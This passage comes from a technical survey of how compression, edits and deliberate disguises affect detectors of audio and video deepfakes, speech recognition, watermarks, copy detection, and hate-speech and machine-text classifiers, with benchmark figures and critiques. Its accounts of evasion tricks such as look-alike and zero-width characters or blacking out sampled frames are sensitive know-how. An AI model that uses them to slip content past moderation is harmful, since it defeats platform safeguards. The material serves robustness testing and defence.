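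Recording conditions also matter. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) halved a detector's equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 by training it on speech from the same source. Before that training, the detector recognised nearly all the fakes but mistook much of the genuine speech for fake. The paper attributes this to codecs, stating that only the genuine recordings had gone through them, but the ASVspoof 5 organisers report that both kinds had. The detector may have treated compression as a sign of fakery, which would produce the same pattern.

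Even Deepfake-Eval-2024 is now out of date as a test of new generators. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that the dataset contains no speech from newer systems such as Dia2 and Maya1.

### Speech recognition

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of inserted, missing and wrong words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that white noise at 10 dB had little effect on the word error rate. Relative to the speech, this noise is more than three times as powerful as the strongest noise Trapeznikov and colleagues used against detectors.

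Speeding up speech can do more harm than adding noise. In *PAREDA* (2026), a test on conversations about language research, OpenAI's Whisper service got about 18% of words wrong on Australian speech at normal speed and 26% at 1.5 times the speed. With white noise labelled "-10dB", it got 22.5% wrong. An SNR of −10 dB would mean the noise had ten times the power of the speech, but the modest rise in errors suggests the noise was 10 dB below the speech, with a tenth of its power. A report should always give the SNR with its sign, because these two readings differ a hundredfold in noise power.

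*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) compared five versions of Whisper on 1,600 recordings with and without reverberation. It reports word error rates of 29% to 55% on the clean recordings, which is far too high for models that got only 2–4% of characters wrong. Each rate also corresponds to a whole number of recordings out of 1,600, so the rates are probably the shares of recordings with at least one error.

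The character error rates are more useful. They rose from 3.7% to 7.5% for the smallest model, from 1.9% to 2.4% for the medium one, and from 3.1% to 4.5% for the largest. However, the share of recordings with an error rose least for the largest model, from 29% to 31%. It may have made fewer but longer mistakes, which a tester using only one measure would have missed.

### Matching music and other recordings

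A music-matching system stores a fingerprint of each track, often based on the strongest peaks in its spectrogram and the time between them. Background noise hides some peaks and adds others, but the system can still match the track using the peaks that remain. A speed change moves all the peaks. At 1.04 times the speed, a peak at 440 hertz moves to about 458, and two peaks that were 1 second apart are now 0.96 seconds apart. If the system rounds these values only slightly, almost no part of the fingerprint matches.

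Testing speed, time stretching and pitch separately and in small steps makes sense, because a 2% change can affect the system even though few listeners would notice it. The test should also include cover versions and different songs that use the same drum loop, to check that looser matching doesn't produce false matches.

### Audio watermarks under ordinary processing

Recent audio watermarks survive ordinary compression well. *StreamMark* (2026) reports that its decoder read over 99.89% of the message correctly after Opus compression and 99.97% with 70% of the audio removed, but 87.26% after MP3 compression at 8 kilobits per second, a very low rate. If errors are independent, a system using the 48-bit rule described earlier for images, which requires 41 matching bits, would detect only about 74% of those MP3 recordings. *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation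 Models* (2025) reports detection directly, as the share of watermarked recordings detected when 1% of unmarked ones trigger a false alarm.

How well a watermark survives noise depends heavily on the noise's type and strength. *P2Mark* (2025) found that its own watermark and the others it tested scored 0.98–0.99 under pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, but only 0.50–0.62 under white noise. But *SoK* (2025), a comparison of published watermarks, lists AudioSeal and three others as robust to Gaussian noise, which is normally white. The two tests may have used different noise strengths, so a claim that a watermark survives noise is hard to interpret without the signal-to-noise ratio.

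Results for time stretching also conflict. *SoK* ranks it among the four most damaging changes, but in *CRAW* (2026) every score stayed at 0.994 or higher when the recording was stretched or shortened by up to 20%.

Pitch shifting is a clearer weakness. In *SoK*, it reduced the share of correctly read bits below 0.6 for every watermark, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while sound quality remained high. The EU code of practice lists pitch shifting among the edits that audio marks should survive, so a company that relies on one of these watermarks should test pitch shifting first.

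## Video: compression, cuts, overlays and changed soundtracks

A video is a series of still images called frames, typically 24 to 60 per second, usually with a soundtrack. Crops, captions and filters affect each frame much as they affect a photograph. But people can also cut a video, speed it up, splice it into another one or replace its sound. Video compression also differs from photo compression, because a video encoder stores most frames only as changes to other frames.

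### How video compression uses neighbouring frames

An H.264 encoder stores an occasional frame, called an I-frame, on its own, much like a JPEG image. Most of the others are P-frames, which the encoder predicts from earlier frames, or B-frames, which it can predict from both earlier and later ones. For each block of pixels in a predicted frame, the encoder looks for a similar block in a frame it has already compressed, then stores how far the block has moved and a rounded version of the difference. In a video of the flooded street, the houses take up almost no data because they barely change, while the ripples on the water take up a lot because they are hard to predict.

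Prediction also spreads errors over time. If rounding erases a faint texture from an I-frame, the frames predicted from it usually lack that texture too. The next I-frame, perhaps two seconds later, may suddenly look sharper, so a low-quality video can seem to pulse. Remnants of an old frame can also trail behind a moving object. Compressing each frame as a separate JPEG does not reproduce these effects.

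A video at 900 kilobits per second and 30 frames per second has an average of less than 4 kilobytes for each frame. Halving the frame rate doubles that average, but objects then move about twice as far between frames, which makes it harder for the codec to predict one frame from another, so it makes sense to test bit rate and frame rate separately before combining them. In H.264, raising the constant rate factor (CRF) by 6 roughly doubles the size of the rounding steps. CRF scales differ between formats, so 28 in H.265 is a different setting from 28 in H.264.

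### Why frame-by-frame changes flicker

Running image-editing code on every frame of a video with new random settings each time makes the picture flicker or shake in ways that ordinary filters and platform processing don't. If the code shifts the brightness by a random amount between −20 and +20 levels, neighbouring frames differ by about 13 levels on average, many times a second. If it rotates each frame by up to five degrees either way, the sides of a 1,920-pixel-wide picture typically jump up or down by about 56 pixels from one frame to the next.

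The flicker might cause a detector that looks for inconsistencies over time to call a real video fake. It also makes frames harder for the encoder to predict, so at a fixed bit rate the picture loses detail, and the brightness test becomes partly a test of heavy compression. The test may be too easy for a classifier that averages its scores over ten separate frames, because some of those frames will have had only a mild change.

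Testers should choose most of an edit's settings at random once per video and apply them to every frame. Some settings, such as the position of a handheld phone filming a screen, should change smoothly from frame to frame. Camera noise stays at about the same strength, but its pattern changes with every frame.

### Cuts, speed changes and splices

Software can trim a video without re-encoding it, but the new start normally has to be an I-frame. A cut requested at second 11 may therefore begin at second 10. If only part of a video is fake, the tester needs to know when that part starts and ends, because the trimmed copy may contain only genuine footage.

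An editor can play a video at 1.5 times the speed by showing all its frames at 45 a second instead of 30, or by dropping every third frame. For a model that takes 16 consecutive frames, the first method leaves the input unchanged, while the second produces larger movements between some frames. Slowing a video down means either showing each frame for longer or creating new frames in between. If a neural network creates them, the specification needs a rule for labelling the video, as it does for neural compression.

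Splicing a short clip into a longer video can hide the clip from a model that samples only a few frames. A classifier that takes ten evenly spaced frames from a five-minute video samples one every 30 seconds, so it would miss a randomly placed ten-second violent clip about two times out of three.

Picture-in-picture, common in reaction videos, shrinks the original and puts other moving content around it. If the original fills a third of the frame's width, it is about 75 pixels wide once a classifier has reduced the frame to 224 pixels. AugLy can place videos as well as images in a mock social media feed. As with image screenshots, testing the shrunken video with a plain grey surround shows whether the small size alone causes a failure. Testing it with a still picture around it then helps to separate the effect of clutter from that of movement.

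### Changing only the sound

People often mute videos, dub them or add music. A tester can reproduce these edits with FFmpeg, copying the compressed frames without re-encoding them so that only the sound differs.

The correct label again depends on the task. For the Deepfake Detection Challenge, Dolhansky and colleagues used voice-conversion software on some clips, whether or not the face was fake. They did not count a converted voice as a deepfake, so a clip with a genuine face and a converted voice was labeled "real". That label is reasonable in a contest about face swaps but would be wrong for a detector meant to catch any AI-generated content.

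*FakeOut* (Knafo and Fried, 2022) describes a deepfake detector that uses both picture and sound. When Knafo and Fried delayed the soundtracks of real videos, the detector gave some of them higher "fake" scores, mainly at delays of 1.3 seconds or more. Small delays are common in real videos, but delays that long are rare. Knafo and Fried leave it to the user to decide whether a badly synchronised video should count as fake.

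### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The contest ran from December 2019 to March 2020, offered a million dollars in prizes and attracted 2,114 participants. Dolhansky and colleagues used 19 augmentations in the test videos. Eleven were general changes, such as blur, rotation, noise, a new frame rate or removal of the sound. The other eight were distractor overlays, including text, shapes, faces and the dog and flower-crown filters common on social media. About 70% of the videos had general changes and about 30% had distractor overlays. The organisers report that 79% of the videos were augmented, which is the share expected if they chose the two kinds independently (1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79).

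The accuracy figures in the table come from Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

| | Public test set | Private test set |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Source | Actors filmed for the contest | Half from such actors, half from the internet |
| Share of deepfakes | 50% | 50% |
| Distractor overlays | Text, shapes and faces | All eight kinds |
| Leading accuracy | 82.56% | 65.18% |

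The 17-point difference in the last row doesn't measure the effect of augmentations, because the public set also contained augmented videos, in about the same proportion. The two scores also belong to different models. Selim Seferbekov's model won on the private set after coming fourth on the public one, and the models that placed second to fifth on the private set had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public one. Entrants could see their public scores during the contest, so the public leader may have been partly fitted to that set.

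The biggest difference was the internet footage, which came from outside the actor recordings used for training. Meta also added makeup tutorials, paintings and other material that might confuse a detector. Dolhansky and colleagues report log loss separately for the two halves. Log loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.693. Seferbekov's model scored 0.198 on the actors' videos, despite the new overlays, and 0.661 on the internet videos. The other four winners showed much the same gap. Augmentations may well have hurt performance, but they can't explain most of the drop, because it was concentrated in the internet half.

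It is also unclear what 65.18% measures, because a second page from Meta (2020) calls the same number "average precision" rather than accuracy. If it is accuracy, the log losses give rough bounds on the accuracy for each half of the videos. With a threshold of 0.5, each wrong answer adds at least 0.693 to the total loss. The average loss on the actors' videos was 0.198, so at most 0.198/0.693, or 29%, of the answers on them were wrong. The model would then have been right on at least 71% of the actors' videos and at most about 59% of the internet videos.

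Papakipos and Bitton's claim that AugLy influenced the top five is plausible, because first and second place were less than 0.0005 apart in log loss. But the internet videos also influenced the order, since Seferbekov's model would have come fourth of the five on the actors' videos alone. To measure the influence of the augmentations, the organisers would have to rank the same models again on unaltered copies of the videos.

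Dolhansky and colleagues found that the flower crown was the hardest distractor overlay, although it hides only some of the forehead. The dog filter caused fewer problems than most, although it hides much more of the face, including the nose and mouth. Flips, blur and rotation were among the easiest general changes, probably because entrants often use them as training augmentations. Dolhansky and colleagues also put the logos of YouTube deepfake channels on genuine videos only, so a model that had learned to associate those logos with deepfakes would wrongly flag these videos. This breaks the usual rule of treating both classes alike, but it is a good way to expose that shortcut.

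### Is a man with a dog's nose real?

Knafo and Fried examined their detector's failures and found 215 test videos with the dog filter, all labelled real. They argue that these videos could count as fake in some contexts, so testers should score them separately. The organisers' rule clearly required a deepfake to have a swapped face produced by a deep neural network, so adding the dog filter doesn't make a video a deepfake.

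Leaving out the 215 videos raised the ROC AUC of the best version of FakeOut from 75.1% to 77.5%. That is a large effect for about 4% of the set, which had 5,000 videos in its released form. If half of those were real, the 215 made up 8.6% of the real ones. ROC AUC is an average over pairs of one fake and one real video, so the score for pairs that include a dog-filter video must be

(75.1 − 0.914 × 77.5) / 0.086 ≈ 50%.

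In other words, the detector could not tell a deepfake from a genuine person wearing a dog filter.

The organisers' label is right for a platform that allows face filters and wants to find face swaps, so the model's errors on these videos are robustness failures. The label should change if a news agency wants to know whether anyone has altered a face. Knafo and Fried noticed the problem only because their model failed on these videos, and removing a category because a model fails on it will nearly always raise the model's score. But they report results both with and without the category.

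### The 2023 Video Similarity Challenge

*The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023) describes a copy-detection contest that ran from December 2022 to April 2023. To make a query, Pizzi and colleagues inserted part of a reference video into another video, then applied two to five AugLy changes to the result. Some queries contained several segments from one or more reference videos. To protect privacy, they blurred people and removed all sound, so the contest tested only the picture.

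The final test had 8,015 queries and about 40,000 reference videos. Of the queries, 1,840 contained a copy and the other 6,175 were distractors. The organisers kept some changes out of the training data. Noise, pixelation, mock video-call grids and imitations of a shaky recording of a screen first appeared in the validation set, and blur and the mock screenshot appeared only in the final test.

The contest had two tasks. In detection, a system had to find the pairs of query and reference videos that shared content. In localisation, it also had to say which seconds of one matched which seconds of the other. Pizzi and colleagues scored both with micro average precision (µAP), which combines the results of all queries in one ranking. For localisation, they adapted precision and recall to the length of the overlap:

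precision = √[(*O*q / *P*q) × (*O*r / *P*r)], recall = √[(*O*q / *T*q) × (*O*r / *T*r)]

*P* is the predicted length, *T* is the true length and *O* is the length of their overlap, each measured in both the query (q) and the reference (r). Suppose that seconds 10–50 of a query come from seconds 20–60 of a reference video. If a system gets the query times right but gives 30–70 for the reference, the overlap is 40 of 40 seconds in the query and 30 of 40 in the reference. Precision and recall are both √(1 × 0.75), or about 0.87.

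| µAP by task | Organisers' baseline | LINE CVL | Friendship First | WeChat CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60.5% | 83.6% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| Localisation | 44.1% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 91.5% |

Speed changes were among the easiest edits for the top three teams, because their systems compared individual frames. The hardest edits mixed frames from several videos, or removed part of the picture or added to it, as crops and mock screenshots do.

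WeChat CV and LINE CVL also trained classifiers to recognise edited videos, so that they could ignore queries that looked unedited. This worked because every copied segment in the contest had been edited. Pizzi and colleagues had tried to prevent this by also editing half of the training and validation queries, but the shortcut still helped. They call the approach unrealistic because it would fail on copies with subtle edits.

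### What the winning system missed

In *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection*, Fojcik and Syga (2025) gave WeChat CV's system 100 exact copies of reference videos. The system recognised none of them because its first step rejected them all as unedited. A test of altered copies should therefore include some unaltered ones.

Fojcik and Syga then tried several temporal edits. They used 1,681 queries from the training data, so the scores below aren't comparable with the contest results. Their system picks frames midway between the moments of greatest change, while the contest winner's takes one frame per second.

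| Edit | Winner's µAP | Fojcik and Syga's µAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.934 | 0.930 |
| Each frame blacked out with 10% probability | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Middle frame of each second blacked out | 0.371 | 0.884 |
| 1.2 times the speed | 0.905 | 0.930 |
| 1.5 times the speed | 0.871 | 0.930 |
| Half the speed | 0.928 | 0.930 |

The third row shows how much damage an evader could do by knowing which frames a system samples. But its figure, 0.3705, also appears in the results for a different method, so one of the entries may be a copying error. Fojcik and Syga describe the black frames as imperceptible, which seems doubtful for a black flash every second. A tester should show a few examples to viewers before counting such an edit as a practical threat.

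Their system's perfect stability under speed changes is also less impressive than it looks. They changed only the frame rate and kept every frame. Because the system chooses frames by comparing each one with the next, it would choose nearly the same frames at any speed. Dropping frames would be a harder test.

### AI-generated video after recompression and sharing

The Deepfake Detection Challenge mostly concerned faces swapped into real footage. Current generators can create the whole scene, and detectors' results on compressed versions of these videos vary widely.

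Moderate compression barely affects one recent detector. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports an average ROC AUC of 96.9% at a CRF of 18, 97.1% at 23 and 97.0% at 28, with real and generated videos compressed the same way. On videos from Google's Veo 2, the AUC fell slightly, from 96.3% to 94.9%. By contrast, the detector in *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (2026) had an accuracy of 74.16% at a CRF of 30. The paper calls this strong robustness because the loss was no more than 16%, but more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

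These two tests only re-encoded the video. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 contest that altered videos in 14 ways, including adding captions or motion blur, changing the speed to between a quarter and twice the original, and filming the video with a webcam. Entrants never saw the test videos. The leading entries detected unaltered generated videos well but did noticeably worse on videos with common edits. The H.264 compression setting (CRF) ranged from 10, which does little visible damage, to 40, which degrades the video badly, so an average over that range shouldn't be used as an estimate for any particular platform.

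The worst result comes from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The study had nine generators continue the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and disasters, then simulated how such videos circulate on social media. Five configurations of multimodal language models fine-tuned to detect generated videos caught an average of 46.0% of them before the simulation and 1.4% after the full simulation.

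Sharing did not cause every failure in that study. Seven more traditional detectors had ROC AUCs of 67.6–98.6% on earlier public data, but even before any simulated sharing, they averaged only 43.9–57.3% on the new videos, which is close to guessing.

Repeated compression can remove the evidence that some detectors use. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) shows a frame generated by Wan2.2 before and after ten rounds of simulated social media compression. The compressed frame had lost most of the fine detail that distinguished it from a real one, and its mix of coarse and fine patterns looked more like that of a real frame. Few videos go through ten rounds, so a tester who simulates repeated sharing should also report the score after one, two and five rounds.

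File format may be a smaller problem for video than for images. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) trained several detectors on real videos in an older format, MPEG-4 Part 2, and generated ones in H.264. This made a noticeable difference to only one of them, compared with training entirely on H.264. But the experiment varied only the format, and detectors could also use frame rate as a shortcut. In Trapeznikov and colleagues' contest, Wan2.1 produced 16 frames a second, while nearly all the real sources averaged 25 or more. Converting real and generated videos to the same frame rate, size and length before the test removes the most obvious clues, though dropped or repeated frames can leave new ones.

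## Text: typing errors, altered characters, emoji and spacing

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, one for each character. The Unicode standard assigns these numbers to more than 150,000 characters, some of which look identical. Platforms rarely degrade text the way they degrade pictures, so most changes come from people who mistype, decorate or disguise what they write. Some of these changes are invisible to a reader but give a model a very different input.

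### Kinds of change

| What changes | Example with "flooded street" | Usual cause | Does the label survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible spelling | "floded street", "FLOODED street", "f.looded street", "flo oded street", "floodedstreet" | Typing slips, emphasis, evasion | Usually |
| Look-alike or invisible characters | No visible difference | Evasion, copying from other documents | Yes, if people can still read it |
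| Styled fonts | The words in bold or handwritten-looking letters | Decoration, evasion | Yes, if people can still read it |
| Emoji | A wave replaces "flooded", or a laughing face follows the phrase | Humour, brevity, evasion | Needs checking |
| Slang substitutes | "street's a pool lol" | Habit, group identity, evasion | Needs checking |

Styled text on social media usually consists of separate Unicode characters rather than fonts. These characters, many intended for mathematics, resemble bold, slanted or handwritten letters. AugLy can produce them, and Papakipos and Bitton also mention bidirectional characters, which control whether text runs from left to right or right to left.

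Emoji and slang edits need more care. Adding a laughing face after "their house flooded" can turn sympathy into mockery. Slang changes quickly, and reviewers can't label a term they don't know, so a list of slang substitutes needs a date and reviewers from the community that uses the terms.

### How one altered character changes the tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives each token's ID number instead of its letters. Common words often have their own token. The table shows how a tokeniser might split "flood", though the exact pieces vary.

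| What the reader sees | What the text contains | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| flood | Five Latin letters | flood |
| flood | A Cyrillic "o" in place of the first Latin one | fl + Cyrillic o + od |
| flood | A zero-width space after "flo" | flo + invisible character + od |
| floood | An extra "o" | flo + ood |

The Latin "o" is number 111 in Unicode and the Cyrillic "о" is number 1086. The model's training data will have contained "flood" many times but hardly ever the pieces in the second row, so the model has learned little about what those pieces mean together.

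Some tokenisers remove zero-width characters. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, added these characters to a 1,000-example test of whether one statement supports another. RoBERTa's score fell from 62.1% to 35.5%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. BERT's score stayed at 53.8% because its tokeniser discards the added characters.

To measure how much depends on the tokeniser, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 small language models that were otherwise identical. They asked the models multiple-choice questions in five languages, with and without changes to the text, and reported the relative drop in accuracy:

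relative drop = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / clean accuracy

Drops are relative, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 0.25. On English text, noise such as typos, look-alikes and spacing errors caused an average drop of 0.15. Styled characters caused an average drop of 0.53, but the model with XGLM's tokeniser, which converts these characters to plain letters, had a drop of only 0.11. In the other four languages, noise caused an average drop of 0.21.

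Larger models were not much more robust. With one tokeniser, the average drop was 0.26 for models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 for one of 7 billion. Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that most of the models answered correctly, so even harmless rewording would probably have lowered the scores a little, but that can't explain the much larger effect of styled characters.

### Why synonyms and paraphrases are harder to label

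Replacing a word can change what a sentence means to a reader, unlike replacing a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one. A common method of synonym replacement hides a word and uses a language model such as BERT to predict others that fit the gap. If "flooded" is hidden in "The street is flooded", the model might suggest "quiet" or "dry", which are grammatical but make the sentence false. Checking that the new word is also an adjective would not catch this.

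Paraphrasing rewrites the whole sentence, so the tester has to check that the new sentence means the same as the original. Programs often keep only paraphrases whose similarity score is above a threshold, but two sentences that differ by a single "not" can have a high score, so people should check a sample.

If a language model paraphrases a paragraph written by a person, the meaning may stay the same, but "human-written" is no longer clearly the right label for testing a detector of machine-written text. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a third category for human writing that a language model has polished, expanded or shortened.

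Character edits can also change a text's meaning. A random typo can turn "now" into "not", and splitting "nowhere" gives "now here". A typo generator that only replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard would avoid the first error, because W and T aren't adjacent.

### Text inside a picture

Before a text classifier can check a caption on a photograph, optical character recognition (OCR) software has to extract the words from the image, though some multimodal models read the image directly. If OCR has a 95% chance of reading each word correctly, independently of the others, it has about a 60% chance of reading a ten-word caption without error.

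OCR removes some edits. If a font draws the Latin and Cyrillic "o" identically, OCR can only tell them apart by the surrounding letters, and will probably return the Latin one in "flood". A zero-width space doesn't show in the image. But small type, blur and decorative lettering can make OCR fail on text that a classifier would have classified correctly from the original characters.

To find the cause of a failure, the tester can run the classifier on the original caption, on the OCR output from a clean picture, and on the OCR output from the altered picture. If the classifier fails only on the last, the alteration caused the OCR to misread the text.

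### Hate-speech classifiers

Bitton and colleagues also tested five hate-speech classifiers on 4,120 texts altered with AugLy. They then repeated the test with a normaliser, a program designed to restore standard characters and spacing before classification. The table shows scores averaged across the five classifiers.

| Change | Altered text | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 74.2% |
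| Merged words | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Typing errors | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Split words | 57.2% | 57.5% |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5% | 73.5% |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9% | 54.2% |
| Styled fonts | 49.9% | 73.6% |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5% | 57.9% |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5% | 74.3% |

The classifiers had already gone through one to four rounds of training on examples that people wrote to fool them. More rounds raised the score on unaltered text, from 57.8% after one round to 81.1% after four. But the classifier with four rounds scored only 49.0% on text with added zero-width characters, so training on difficult wording had not prepared it for unusual characters.

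On a second test set, HateCheck, zero-width characters reduced one classifier's score from 36% to zero. None of the five classifiers scored above 50% on HateCheck even with unaltered text, probably because the test used only hateful examples but averaged the score over both classes.

These results are several years old, and the strength of each edit varied at random, so they don't show how many characters must change before a model fails. More recent tests often use a program that chooses its edits based on a classifier's output. *HateBench* (2025) describes character, word and sentence edits of this kind to machine-written hate speech. The resulting failure rates aren't comparable with those for fixed augmentations, because the program keeps searching for a version that the classifier gets wrong. They also go out of date. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which repeats the experiment,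 had to replace one of the three classifiers because its provider had deprecated it.

### Detectors of machine-written text

In *RAID*, the best-known test of these detectors, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) applied 11 kinds of edit to text from 11 language models. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts, then measured the share of machine-written texts it detected. The table gives results for four of the openly available detectors.

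| Change | RoBERTa-Large | RADAR | GLTR | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 70.9% | 62.6% | 79.6% |
| Common misspellings | 39.5% | 69.5% | 59.8% | 78.0% |
| Added spaces | 40.1% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 70.1% |
| Look-alike characters | 21.3% | 59.3% | 24.3% | 37.7% |
| Synonyms | 79.4% | 67.5% | 31.2% | 43.5% |
| Paraphrase | 72.9% | 67.3% | 47.2% | 80.3% |

GLTR and Binoculars rely on how predictable a text is to a language model. An odd character or an unexpected synonym makes machine-written text less predictable, and therefore more like human writing. RoBERTa-Large improved after both synonym replacement and paraphrasing. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the models used for these edits made the text more like the GPT-2 output the detector was trained on. An average over all the edits would have hidden both effects. Commercial detectors varied just as much. Look-alike characters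 reduced one detector's score from 85.0% to 9.3% and left another's almost unchanged.

The number of altered characters also matters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alike characters on a RoBERTa detector that caught every unaltered machine-written text. With 5% of characters replaced, about 15 per text, the detector missed 13% of the texts. It missed 32% when 10% of characters were replaced and 41% at 20%, with no further increase at 30%. Testing only at 30% would not have shown that most of the increase in missed texts occurs below 15%. The paper attributes the failures to rare or unknown tokens. Rare tokens are the more likely cause, because RoBERTa's tokeniser splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces instead of marking it as unknown.

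*DetectRL-X* extends this kind of test to eight languages and more recent language models. Wu and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision and recall, and averaged it over human-written and machine-written text. Binoculars scored 75.9% on ordinary text, 53.5% on paraphrases and 45.6% on text with character edits. A detector that gave every text the same label would score about 33% on a balanced set.

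Wu and colleagues write that trained classifiers also do much worse under such edits. But the best one averaged 95.6% over eight tests, including the one with character edits. Even if it scored 100% on the other seven, it must have scored about 65% on that one.

### Language models given typing errors

Current language models can often read misspelled text, but how often depends on the task and how realistic the errors are. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages. Their program replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps letters based on each language's keyboard layout. It is more likely to alter longer words and never alters numbers, since changing "15" to "16" in a maths problem would change the answer.

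The table compares Gemma 3 4B's scores on school maths problems containing errors from this program, random letter changes, or errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history. It includes only languages covered by all three methods. A rate of 10% means one error for every ten words.

| Error rate | Random changes | Wikipedia errors | Keyboard-based errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
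| 40% | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

At the highest rate, the choice of method made a difference of almost 27 points. People judged 10 of 15 English sentences with keyboard-based errors to be natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 with random errors, so random changes probably overstate the harm from ordinary typing errors. The Wikipedia errors are real, but some replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which can make the original answer wrong.

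Zhao and colleagues found smaller losses when models only had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. In some model families, larger models lost less. At an error rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Across the Gemma models, scores fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, while English scores rose slightly. All 18 models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so these figures may not hold for the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

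*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that those chatbots can recognise many look-alike characters, but not all. The researchers searched for characters that people could read and the models could not, so their examples show that such characters exist but not how common they are.

### Normalising the text instead of retraining the model

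When a new character edit starts to cause failures, a developer can collect examples and retrain the model, or add a rule to a normaliser. Adding a rule is much quicker than retraining, and several models can share it. Bitton and colleagues' normaliser processed about 77 texts a second on one processor, so 100,000 comments would take around 22 minutes.

It replaces look-alike characters and styled letters with ordinary letters and removes zero-width characters. It also removes punctuation marks between the letters of a word if there are too many, unless the word looks like a web address. Where users have replaced letters in common offensive words with symbols, it restores the original words.

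In the table of hate-speech results, normalisation almost completely reversed the effects of zero-width characters, Unicode look-alikes and styled fonts. It only partly repaired added punctuation and spaces, and it did nothing for typing errors, which it wasn't designed to correct. Fixing those requires some knowledge of words. *Normalizing Text using Language Modelling based on Phonetics and String Similarity* (2020) similarly argues that text-message spelling varies too much from person to person for fixed rules, and proposes a learned normaliser.

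The normaliser helped much less against people trying to get past it than against AugLy's edits. Security specialists wrote 98 hateful texts and had access to the normaliser's code for half of the session. Normalisation raised the classifiers' average score on these texts only from 39.5% to 41.3%. Many of the texts used typing errors or keyboard look-alikes, and some replaced words with emoji. The gains on AugLy's edits were large partly because the normaliser had rules for exactly those edits.

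Normalising the training data as well can make detectors worse. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on either original or normalised data, then tested them on *RAID*'s hidden test set. The table gives the share of machine-written texts each detector caught when wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones.

| Training data | Test input | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces |
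|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Not normalised | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Original | Not normalised | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Original | Normalised | 96.98% | 96.98% |

The original training data included altered copies of the same articles. Normalisation turned many of these into exact duplicates, which the usual clean-up removes, so the detector in the first row had less training data, with no altered characters in it. The last two rows use the same trained detector and differ only in whether the input was normalised. The detector's score of 96.98% equals its score on unedited text.

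Normalising the input made little difference to the other ten categories in the test, including paraphrases. Bitton and colleagues recommend combining normalisation for character edits with retraining for changes of wording. The results of Mady and colleagues support normalising character edits, but adding paraphrases to the training data did not improve their best detector.

### What normalisation damages

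Mady and colleagues' normaliser removes accents and all of Unicode's invisible formatting characters. They tested it only on English, where this is mostly harmless. In Spanish, it would turn "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), so a classifier could label a birthday greeting as obscene.

Correct Persian spelling requires one of the invisible characters, the zero-width non-joiner. In "mi-khāham" ("I want"), it keeps the prefix from connecting to the verb, and removing it runs the two parts together. A related character, the zero-width joiner, combines emoji. The woman firefighter emoji consists of a woman and a fire engine with a joiner between them, so a normaliser that removes the joiner leaves two separate emoji.

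Mapping every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter would corrupt ordinary Russian. A safer rule changes only words that mix the two alphabets, such as "flood" with a Cyrillic "o". This rule misses English words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as "cocoa", which the normaliser can detect only from the language of the surrounding words.

Converting styled characters to plain ones can also lose information. NFKC, a common Unicode method, turns 10² into 102. It protects XGLM's tokeniser from styled letters, but Altıntaş and colleagues point out that the tokeniser then can't represent or generate such formatting faithfully.

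Rules for removing accents and other marks have to differ by language. Persian text remains valid without its optional vowel marks, but removing the tilde from "año" does harm. Variations in accents and other marks caused an average relative drop of 0.44 in the non-English *TokSuite* tests, so removing optional marks may help a model.

To check whether normalisation does damage, a tester can run the classifier on unaltered posts before and after normalising them, and count the answers that change in each language. People who read the language should then review the posts whose answers changed. It also makes sense to keep the original text so that moderators can see what the user wrote.

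## Combining several changes: the Image Similarity Challenge

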